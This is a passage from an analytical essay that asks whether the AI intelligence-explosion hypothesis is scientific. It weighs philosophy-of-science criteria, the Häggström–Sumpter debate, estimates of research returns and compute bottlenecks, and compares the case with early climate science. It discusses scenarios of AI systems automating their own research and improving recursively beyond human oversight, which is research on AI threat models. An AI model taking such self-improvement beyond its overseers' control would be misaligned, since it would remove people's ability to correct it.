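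Someone who puts Yudkowsky's k below 1 could have predicted that too, so it does not favour the hypothesis over its rivals. The hypothesis's distinctive prediction is acceleration caused by AI, and Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. By Lakatos's standard, the programme now makes new predictions, but the distinctive one has not come true.

Lakatos wanted scientists to be lenient with young research programmes, which may need decades to get going, but he expected research foundations to refuse money to degenerating ones. A funder who follows him has to decide how old this programme is. Good published his argument in 1965, but most of the work that anyone could check against data is only a few years old.

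### Laudan's objection to the whole question

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that every criterion for separating science from non-science had failed and that philosophers should stop looking for one. He thought that the activities people call science have too little in common, and that falsifiability is too permissive because it counts even the claim that the Earth is flat as scientific.

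Laudan had made a similar point about creationism in 1982, after a federal judge in Arkansas ruled that it was not science, partly because nobody could falsify it. Laudan replied that creationists make many testable claims, for instance about the age of the Earth, and that scientists have tested these claims and found them false. Anyone who calls the claims untestable can't also say that they failed the tests. Laudan wanted people to drop words like "unscientific" and ask how well the evidence supports each claim.

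This advice would have shortened the 2013 debate. Without the label "nonsense", Sumpter's remaining claim is that the intelligence explosion had little empirical support at the time, and Häggström largely accepted that. But a research council cannot examine the evidence for every proposal in equal depth, so it needs some rough way of sorting them. Laudan's argument is a reason not to treat that sorting as a judgment about which ideas are true.

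### Pigliucci's continuum

In 2013, Pigliucci replied to Laudan that a concept can be useful even if nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for it, and that fields can be more or less scientific. He compared fields on two scales, empirical knowledge and theoretical understanding. Evolutionary biology does well on both, while astrology does well on neither. He had used the term "almost science" in *Nonsense on Stilts* (2010) for cases in between, such as string theory, which has elaborate mathematics but hardly any tests.

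Pigliucci's 2009 post in Rationally Speaking suggests that he would have ranked the intelligence explosion low at that time. He wrote that extrapolation is a bad way to predict anything unless one understands the causes behind the trend, and that nobody understood them for intelligence. One reader extrapolated from a century of cycling speeds that cyclists would one day break the sound barrier, unless something prevented it. Pigliucci also thought that AI had little to show after decades of attempts, but this part of his case is out of date.

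His demand for a causal account has been only partly met. The model behind r provides a simple one, but Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in ability when measuring software quality, and that the estimates of r rest on limited data. With a simple theory and few measurements, the hypothesis belongs among the almost sciences, though it ranks higher than it did in 2009.

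### Sumpter's loop

Sumpter's own criterion was whether researchers repeatedly use a model to make predictions, compare them with data and revise the model. Whether a hypothesis meets this criterion can change as people get new data and models, whereas Popper's test concerns a statement's logical form, which doesn't change.

Four years later, some defenders were still arguing without much reference to working AI systems. Dubhashi said that talk of AI systems rewriting themselves showed ignorance of the state of AI. Häggström answered that such arguments concern what might happen after a breakthrough, possibly in the distant future. A commenter replied that recent progress in AI must then be irrelevant. Häggström rejected that conclusion, but the commenter had found a real difficulty, because nobody can use existing systems to revise a hypothesis if nothing about those systems bears on it.

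That has changed for some parts of the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues report that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Anyone who had projected the older trend would have had to revise it, as in Sumpter's loop. The loop can't yet be completed for the explosion itself. Researchers have estimated r from past data, but nobody can check what those estimates imply about full automation until AI systems do nearly all of the research.

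### Deduction from tested parts

Häggström mainly argued that a claim can be scientific even if nobody can test it directly. His example, in a footnote, was the hypothesis that a newborn child immersed from head to toe in fuming nitric acid for 30 minutes will not survive. As far as he knew, nobody had tested this, and he hoped nobody would, but the evidence for it is overwhelming because it follows from well-established chemistry and physiology. Likewise, he argued, nobody can dismiss the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely around 2100 as unscientific.

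The principle is sound, since astronomers could say nothing about the centre of the Sun without it. But the acid argument works because each step has independent support: the acid destroys living tissue, skin and lungs are living tissue, a child cannot live without them, and half an hour is more than enough time.

Häggström did not write out the steps for the intelligence explosion, and he conceded that none of the data he listed, such as Moore's law, implies an explosion on its own. Deduction makes a hypothesis scientific only if people can test every premise, including those that connect the facts to the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that iron rusts, that if iron rusts there will be an intelligence explosion by 2100, and that there will therefore be one. The logic is valid and chemists have confirmed the first premise, but nobody has any reason to believe the second.

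Chan and colleagues have since supplied much of what was missing. Their case for an explosion driven by software comes down to roughly five premises:

- AI systems take over practically all AI research.
- r is above 1 at that point and stays there long enough.
- A shortage of computing for experiments does not hold the AI researchers back.
- A shortage of training data does not hold them back either.
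- Tasks that AI cannot do, and slow processes such as long training runs, do not set the pace.

People can investigate each of these, so the deduction passes the test that Häggström's list did not. But a deduction is no stronger than its premises. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their separate probabilities. Chan and colleagues attach no probabilities to the steps, so the figures below are only illustrations.

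| Probability of each step | Probability that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |

The acid case resembles the top row. Someone who gives each premise about AI a probability of 0.8 should still give the whole chain only about one chance in three. For the chain to be more likely than not, each premise needs a probability of at least 0.87.

Independence is a strong assumption. AI researchers who are good enough to get by with few experiments might also get by with little data. If the first step has a probability of 0.8, and each later step has a probability of 0.95 given the earlier ones, the probability that all of them hold is 0.65.

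There may also be another route to the conclusion, since Chan and colleagues mention that AI could speed up hardware development as well as software development. If an independent chain through hardware also had a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one chain succeeds would be 0.55. A critic can also unfairly lower the probability by splitting one step into two and giving each half the whole step's probability of 0.8.

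The arithmetic helps determine how probable the hypothesis is, but not whether it is scientific. A chain of premises with a probability of 0.03 is as scientific as one with a probability of 0.995 if people can test every premise in both.

### Darwin and the proportion of deduction

In the comments under Häggström's reply, Sumpter answered that good scientists get their data right before they build on them. Darwin sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about how they bred animals before he sketched his tree of life. Sumpter knew of no case in science where a model had led to good predictions without such a basis. If the people writing about the intelligence explosion had been his PhD students, he would have sent them back to the data. He found Yudkowsky's paper full of theory, logical argument and "historical name-dropping".

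The comparison with Darwin is somewhat unfair, because he could collect the plants and animals he was explaining, while nobody can observe an event that has not happened. The number of pages given to data is also a crude measure, since one well-chosen measurement may be better evidence than a long catalogue. The Higgs boson is a closer comparison. Physicists predicted this particle in 1964 and did not observe it directly until 2012, but they had deduced it within a body of theory that experiments supported more and more strongly. This fits both Häggström's principle and Sumpter's demand for a good empirical base. Sumpter was right that the literature on the intelligence explosion had no comparable base in 2013.

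Häggström suggested in closing that the two of them accept different proportions of deduction and observation. He doubted that anyone could state a general rule for this, and he saw no other way at present to make progress on the question. The commenter AlphaCeph gave a reason for allowing more deduction here, which was that people who wait for the details of a machine smarter than they are may learn them too late. In nearly every field so far, by contrast, nobody had gained anything by theorising about a technology before its details were known.

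That is a reason to start research early, but it does not make an untested premise more reliable. The quality of a case's weakest premise matters much more than its proportion of deduction. The conclusion about the newborn child is all deduction, without any direct observation, and nobody doubts it. Häggström and Sumpter could have settled more of their dispute by writing down the premises and asking which were supported by data.

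### Bengio's two positions

In *Superintelligence*, an essay from about 2022, Bengio found "no scientific basis" for predictions about the pace of AI progress. In a September 2026 paper, Chan, Bengio and colleagues concluded from preliminary evidence that AI progress could accelerate radically. The hypothesis, the evidence or the standard must have changed in between.

The hypothesis changed in part. In 2022 Bengio was responding to claims in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029, that it would be a billion times smarter by mid-century, and that the next hundred years would bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. Chan and colleagues make their claim conditional on automation and don't predict how many times smarter than humans AI would become. Bengio also believed in 2022 that people would be able to build machines smarter than themselves,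 and doubted only that they could build wildly smarter ones, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow.

Both sets of claims still include claims about the pace of progress, for which Bengio had seen no scientific basis. Progress of 20,000 years in a century is a 200-fold speed-up on average. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck emerges.

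The evidence changed more. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems could complete only research tasks lasting seconds in 2023, while the best now complete some that take experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues could also draw on estimates of r, which give their forecast a model that the newspaper's forecast lacked. In 2013, Sumpter advised doubters to talk to researchers at a machine learning conference, whose field he thought was in crisis for lack of progress. Several of the best-known researchers in that field have now signed a paper that takes the hypothesis seriously. Although their signatures are not data, Sumpter's advice no longer supports his conclusion.

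Bengio's standard for action hardly changed. In 2022 he argued that governments should regulate powerful technologies immediately because nobody knows how fast they will advance, and in 2026 he, Chan and their colleagues asked governments to prepare under similar uncertainty. His standard for forecasts loosened somewhat. He had warned that the more precise such a prediction seems, the warier people should be of it, but the 2026 paper extends a recent trend to suggest, tentatively, that AI systems will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The paper doesn't explain why any of its authors changed their minds, so it doesn't show what persuaded Bengio.

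### The verdict for each version

The versions of the hypothesis differ too much for a single answer.

- An intelligence explosion will happen some day. This is not a scientific hypothesis, because no observation could count against it.
- An intelligence explosion is likely around 2100. Its status depends on the deduction behind it. In 2013 nobody in the debate had written one out, and Sumpter's "(at present) unscientific" was fair. Chan and colleagues' premises fill part of the gap, but they concern the next few years and say little about 2100, so this is almost science at best.
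- Superintelligence is within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered. This becomes scientific once its author defines superintelligence and lists what would count as hampering. Without the list, it has the same fault as Chalmers's defeaters.
- Machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and human history breaks. Researchers can test the acceleration if they agree on a measure. They cannot test the orders of magnitude without a unit of intelligence, so Thorstad's target is only partly a scientific hypothesis.
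- AI capabilities will become infinite in finite time. Laudan's treatment of creationism fits here. The claim is open to scientific assessment and it is false, because physical limits rule it out.
- AI progress will keep speeding up without more staff or hardware. This is a scientific hypothesis now. It stands or falls with measurable quantities such as r, and the estimates could favour either side. Chan and colleagues cite three of them, and the uncertainty ranges of two include values below 1.
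- Automation will compress years of AI progress into months or less. People can already test the premises, and they could test the whole after full automation. Until someone fixes a measure of progress, though, two researchers could look at the same data and disagree about whether it had happened.
- Within three years of a handover to AI, there will be a half-year with as much progress as the five years before it. This satisfies Popper in full. Sumpter's loop can start on its premises today, but it cannot close on the prediction until a company hands over its research.

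## Taking stock of the evidence

A hypothesis can be testable and still improbable. The evidence for an intelligence explosion was thin when Häggström and Sumpter argued about it, and most of today's measurable evidence has appeared since 2022.

### The data of 2013

In his reply to Sumpter, Häggström cited Moore's law, the emergence of intelligent life and research on human biases as evidence. Observations support a hypothesis to the extent that they are more likely if it is true than if it is false, and all three were weak evidence by that test.

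People improved computer chips for decades before the debate, and they would have done so whether or not machines will one day improve themselves. The trend could help someone guess when powerful hardware would become cheap, but not whether AI progress would then accelerate. Chip companies also had to spend far more on research over time to keep up the pace. Thorstad cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

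Human intelligence proves that a physical system can think as well as a person, but it evolved over hundreds of millions of years, without brains redesigning themselves. A commenter named RobertM later argued from the same fact that humans must be close to the stupidest beings that could design something smarter than themselves, so there should be plenty of room for greater intelligence. If he is right, machines could become much more intelligent than humans, but how fast they would do so remains an open question.

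Research on biases is about the people who judge the hypothesis, and it gives them a reason to trust their first reactions less, whether they find the idea thrilling or silly.

Philosophers had more direct arguments. Chalmers claimed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not invent the computer.

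Bostrom argued in 2014 that AI improves at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. He supported this by claiming that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If that were true, a machine that added to the effort would speed up progress considerably. But *Summary* (Harris 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, points out that the effort had not been constant. The eighteenfold increase in effort that weakens Häggström's example also weakens Bostrom's.

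### Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could grow as fast as the hypothesis requires. He begins with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, where an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability. He writes that it isn't enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

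How much evidence to demand depends on the prior. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence about 1,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false to reach even odds. Someone who starts at 1 in 20 needs a factor of 19. Thorstad doesn't give a figure, and he is discussing a version in which machines end up as far above people as people are above mice. A low prior for that version need not apply to a tenfold speed-up. *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend.

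Another reply is that accelerating growth isn't extraordinary. David Roodman's 2020 analysis of economic history suggests that world output has followed a hyperbola over the very long run, with the percentage growth rate rising. In the discussion under Harris's article, Jaime Sevilla wrote that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called this deeply misleading. He answered that the fastest growth anyone has sustained is exponential, which means the growth rate is constant. The world has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but he denied that growth accelerated within any of them. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounded very similar to saying that growth had accelerated over time.

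Estimates of output in ancient times are too rough to show whether growth followed a smooth curve or a series of steps. Either way, growth rates have risen before, so it would be a mistake to give a further rise a tiny prior. But the earlier increases took centuries. Sevilla's fastest modern example, China in the 2000s, grew at about 10 percent a year, which multiplies an economy by 2.6 in a decade. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who joined the same discussion, would call it a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, which takes about 26 percent a year. The historical record makes an acceleration of that kind less outlandish, but it contains no precedent for a thousandfold gain in 18 months.

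RobertM asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion itself. Measurements of the feedback loop are the obvious candidate, but few existed in 2024.

### Ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the easy ideas are running out no matter who does the research.

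Declining research productivity is well documented, but it does not settle whether a feedback loop accelerates. That depends on whether r, the number of doublings of output that each doubling of research input brings, is above 1. In Thorstad's own example, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort grew eighteenfold over the same period, it doubled about 4.2 times, which makes r about 5. This figure is not a reliable estimate of r for AI software, because chip makers also spent heavily on factories. But it does show that r was far above 1 in the chip industry even though ideas became much harder to find.

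Sevilla made the theoretical version of this point. In standard models of economic growth, ideas get harder to find, but growth is still hyperbolic if AI can do most useful work and people can turn output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he wanted a strong argument to outweigh them.

His third reason is bottlenecks. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related case in which AI helps improve only one of two programs that a company needs, each of which uses half of the computing. Even if AI cuts that program's computing to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, so the apparent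 explosion is brief.

Several commenters answered that researchers can work around a shortage. If data run out, they can look for algorithms that need less data or use computing power to produce more. This is true of some inputs but may not be true of all. A better answer, for the looser definitions of an intelligence explosion, is that a bottleneck might stop the speed-up only after it reaches tenfold. Thorstad's bottleneck would prevent machines from improving by many orders of magnitude, but it could still allow a few very disruptive years.

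His fourth reason is physical constraints. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits constrain hardware much more than software. Since 2019, better algorithms have cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, and this did not require smaller transistors. But companies still need buildings and electricity to test algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

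### Whether more computing means more intelligence

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each, an exponential increase in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad says that anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors must accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

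Whether the gains look linear depends on the choice of scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings showed. The Jones model also avoids the problem, because it only requires AI researchers to become more numerous, not more intelligent.

A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* questioned that assumption, arguing that running two copies of an AI system is not the same as hiring two researchers, since a new colleague brings different training and ideas while a copy brings the same ones. Davidson's co-author answered with the example of Ava, an imaginary researcher at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava could retrain and specialise, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring would have to settle for less and less talented people. The reader accepted that a few copies would help but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind spots.

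Suppose that doubling the number of copies multiplies useful research effort by 2^γ. If γ is 1, doubling the copies doubles useful effort, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. If γ is 0.5, each doubling adds only 41 percent, and r has to be above 2. The co-author felt confident that γ is about 1, but neither of them had a measurement.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r for AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who published them in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

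Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each area as a stand-in for research input. They compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency and worked out which values of r in the Jones model fitted both. The ranges of r for two areas extend below 1.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research input. For example, language models use "residual connections", which pass information past some layers of a network, and the idea owes much to computer vision research that a count of language papers misses. The error could go in either direction, but Ho and Whitfill suspected that it makes r too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would lower the growth of the input and raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that the rate had been constant.

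They therefore tried a second method, with data from OpenAI for the years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Steady progress makes r equal to the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. The company's spending on compute grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. These are continuous rates, so 1.3 means that spending multiplied by about 3.7 every year. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending and weighted the two inputs accordingly. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, or threefold a year:

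r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

This is just below the threshold, and it assumes that compute for experiments would keep growing along with the AI workforce. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, only the labour third of the input would grow, and the effective value of r would fall to about 0.32. The same correction lowers the three estimates from papers to between 0.4 and 0.63. An r of 1.9 would stay above 1 only if compute accounted for at most 47 percent of the input.

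The laboratory estimate is also sensitive to the rate of software progress, for which Cunningham and colleagues list widely different estimates. One study of pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model, found that efficiency at the largest scale rises 2.5-fold a year. Others put progress at threefold, or at 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process. The table shows the calculation repeated with each rate and everything else unchanged.

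| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Continuous rate | r | r with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

If compute grows, r can be above or below 1, depending on which estimate of past progress is right, but if the supply of chips is fixed, r is below 1 in every row. Whether AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips therefore matters more than the exact value of r.

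### Whether compute is a bottleneck

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training small systems and measuring the results. OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nearly all the rest went to experiments and other training that did not end up in a product.

Suppose a company has a thousand times as many researchers but no extra chips for experiments. If labour and compute are perfect substitutes, and labour starts with a third of the weight, research input rises more than 300-fold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute, research input does not rise. The calculation that gave 0.32 uses an assumption between these two, under which research input rises 10-fold.

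In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the price of compute relative to labour to try to estimate how easily one can replace the other. If companies shift heavily from people to chips when chips become cheaper, the two are good substitutes. If companies keep using them in much the same proportions, each is of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

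The main uncertainty is whether experiments have to grow as AI systems grow. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs expand, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Some ideas that work in small systems fail in large ones, which is a reason to think experiments must grow. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small systems, and AI researchers might get better at this.

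Fixed hardware could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for pretraining improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the largest, so many improvements are fully useful only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10 and A rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 10 to 100. Raising A further adds nothing without more hardware.

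But companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large systems. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds and find them. We cannot tell from past data how successful that search would be.

AI systems that do research also run on chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that the company finds them valuable, but outsiders can't tell how large the share is now without knowing where it started.

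### The 15 percent threshold

Estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback loop already sustains itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale for comparing AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

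Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to be above 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from software efficiency)

For the return to research they use 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled every year. The third quantity, about 6.5, comes from the relation between training compute and index scores, in which doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds as much. The second quantity then has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

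No study has measured the gain in this form, so the estimate here is rough. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. By this reckoning, each point of capability leads to only about 0.56 of a point in the next round, which puts Yudkowsky's k below 1.

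Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers by METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, these would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also depends on compute, so a person who works four times as fast does not make the whole project four times as fast.

Two other assumptions favour the opposite conclusion. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent exceeds. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. If it rose steadily from zero over the 16 points and the fourfold figure is accurate, the latest point was worth about 17 percent, which is also above the original threshold.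 With the same steady rise but only a twofold overall gain, the latest point was worth about 9 percent.

Their paper also contains a second, more pessimistic way to estimate the missing quantity. An older study implies that one index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the same quality. The effect on all research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running those AI researchers. At 30 percent per point, running them would have to take up about half of all research spending before the loop sustained itself. At 15 percent, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the older study is out of date, and no company has published the spending share.

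The calibration is better evidence than anything either side had in 2013, because researchers can replace each number with a better one. On the available figures, the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the margin is too small and the inputs too uncertain to say how long that will last.

### Company figures and outside tests

Much of the evidence for rapid automation comes from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's claim that the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning work it completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring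 the pace of AI development.

Even an accurate figure for the share of the work AI does would not show how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people needed as long as before for the rest, the research would go 1.35 times as fast. Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the number of lines does not measure how good the code is.

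In a test that comes closer to measuring research judgement, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step of a project. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is part of research, but someone also has to decide what is worth studying.

Results on other research tasks are more uneven. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system generated its own ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. AI systems do best on optimisation problems, where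 a computer can immediately check whether a change helped.

### What researchers believe

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

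Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

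These answers are compatible, since a person can worry about an event because it would be severe without thinking it likely. The interviewers also did not collect probabilities, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to how likely researchers think an explosion is.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff may have seen up close how earlier predictions of failure turned out wrong, or people who already believed in such automation may have chosen to work there. Sceptical participants added that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate. One academic said that colleagues who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that academics avoided it for fear of losing funding. If so, a reviewer should not treat the shortage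 of academic work on the hypothesis as evidence that academics have examined and rejected it.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. A single author identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions on the main questions. The interviews are useful for finding out which reasons researchers give, but they cannot establish how common each view is in the field.

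In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software, would triple its pace by 2029. The median probability was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Both groups therefore considered it unlikely but far from negligible. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. His figure is not directly comparable with METR's because it concerns automation rather than acceleration.

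### Which links have data behind them

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal between the links that connect better AI to faster progress.

| Link | Available evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency is rising | Yearly gains of 2.5-fold to tenfold | Measured, with wide disagreement |
| More training compute yields more capable systems | Index scores and training compute | Measured |
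| Better algorithms yield as much as more compute | Gundlach's results cast doubt on it | Assumed |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Company reports and a few outside trials | Mostly self-reported |
| More capable AI makes research faster | Surveys of staff | Self-reported |
| r is above 1 | Counts of papers, OpenAI's growth | Estimated from stand-ins |
| Labour can replace compute for experiments | Relative prices | Inconclusive |
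| Companies spend enough on running AI researchers | None published | No data |
| New training data keep coming | Success in mathematics and coding | Indirect, and uneven across fields |
| Hard-to-automate tasks do not set the pace | A theoretical model | No data |
| Slow processes do not set the pace | Length of present training runs | No direct evidence |

The supply of training data is a particular concern outside computing. Chan and colleagues expect the text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that work, but in biology, checking whether an attempt works may require a slow and costly experiment. AI progress could therefore accelerate in fields where computers can check the answers and continue at its old pace elsewhere.

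There is only theory about tasks that resist automation. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, which includes both hardware and software, an explosion can occur if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. No data show which tasks will remain or how much they would delay the rest.

Long training runs are the most obvious slow process. Chan and colleagues do not know how far companies can avoid them by improving a finished model several times.

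## Comparing it with climate science

Häggström gave climate projections for the distant future as an example of claims that are scientific although nobody can test them directly. Climate models derive these projections from observable processes, such as the greenhouse effect, the movement of carbon between air, land and sea, and the increase in water vapour as air warms. He granted that the projections are incomparably better founded than any forecast of an intelligence explosion, and he pointed out that the study of intelligence explosions is very young.

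Sumpter thought that youth had little to do with it. In the comments under Häggström's post, he wrote that climate science had developed mainly because it had more data, not because people had had more time to think.

The history of climate science helps decide between them. Good published his argument in 1965, so it was 61 years old in 2026. The first calculation of how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth dates from 1896. Sixty-one years later, in 1957, nobody had yet shown that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air was rising.

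### The first sixty years

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the calculation in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground* (1896). He wanted to explain the ice ages. He used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of the heat radiation reaching the ground from the Moon to work out how much heat radiation water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. He concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. He had crude measurements of the absorption, but could only conjecture that the amount of carbon dioxide had ever changed enough to matter. The work took months of arithmetic by hand but little money.

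His sense of timing was as poor as Good's, but he erred in the other direction. He expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to take thousands of years to double at the rate people burned coal in the 1890s. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the concentration was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before the Industrial Revolution and about 431 ppm in April 2026, which is already more than halfway to a doubling.

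Arrhenius's hypothesis was testable from the start, but the first test was misleading. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström published a laboratory test which suggested that extra carbon dioxide would absorb hardly any more heat, and most experts then dropped the hypothesis for decades. The test overlooked the thin upper air from which heat escapes into space.

Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, revived the idea in 1938. He collected temperatures from about 150 weather stations, found that they had risen by roughly 0.3 °C in fifty years, and calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2 °C of warming. He had real data on temperature, but to show that carbon dioxide had risen, he had to select the nineteenth-century measurements he trusted, and meteorologists doubted that he had selected them fairly. The counts of papers that Ho and Whitfill used to estimate r, the returns to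 research, are similarly makeshift evidence. Nobody paid Callendar for this work, which he did in his spare time, as Häggström did his.

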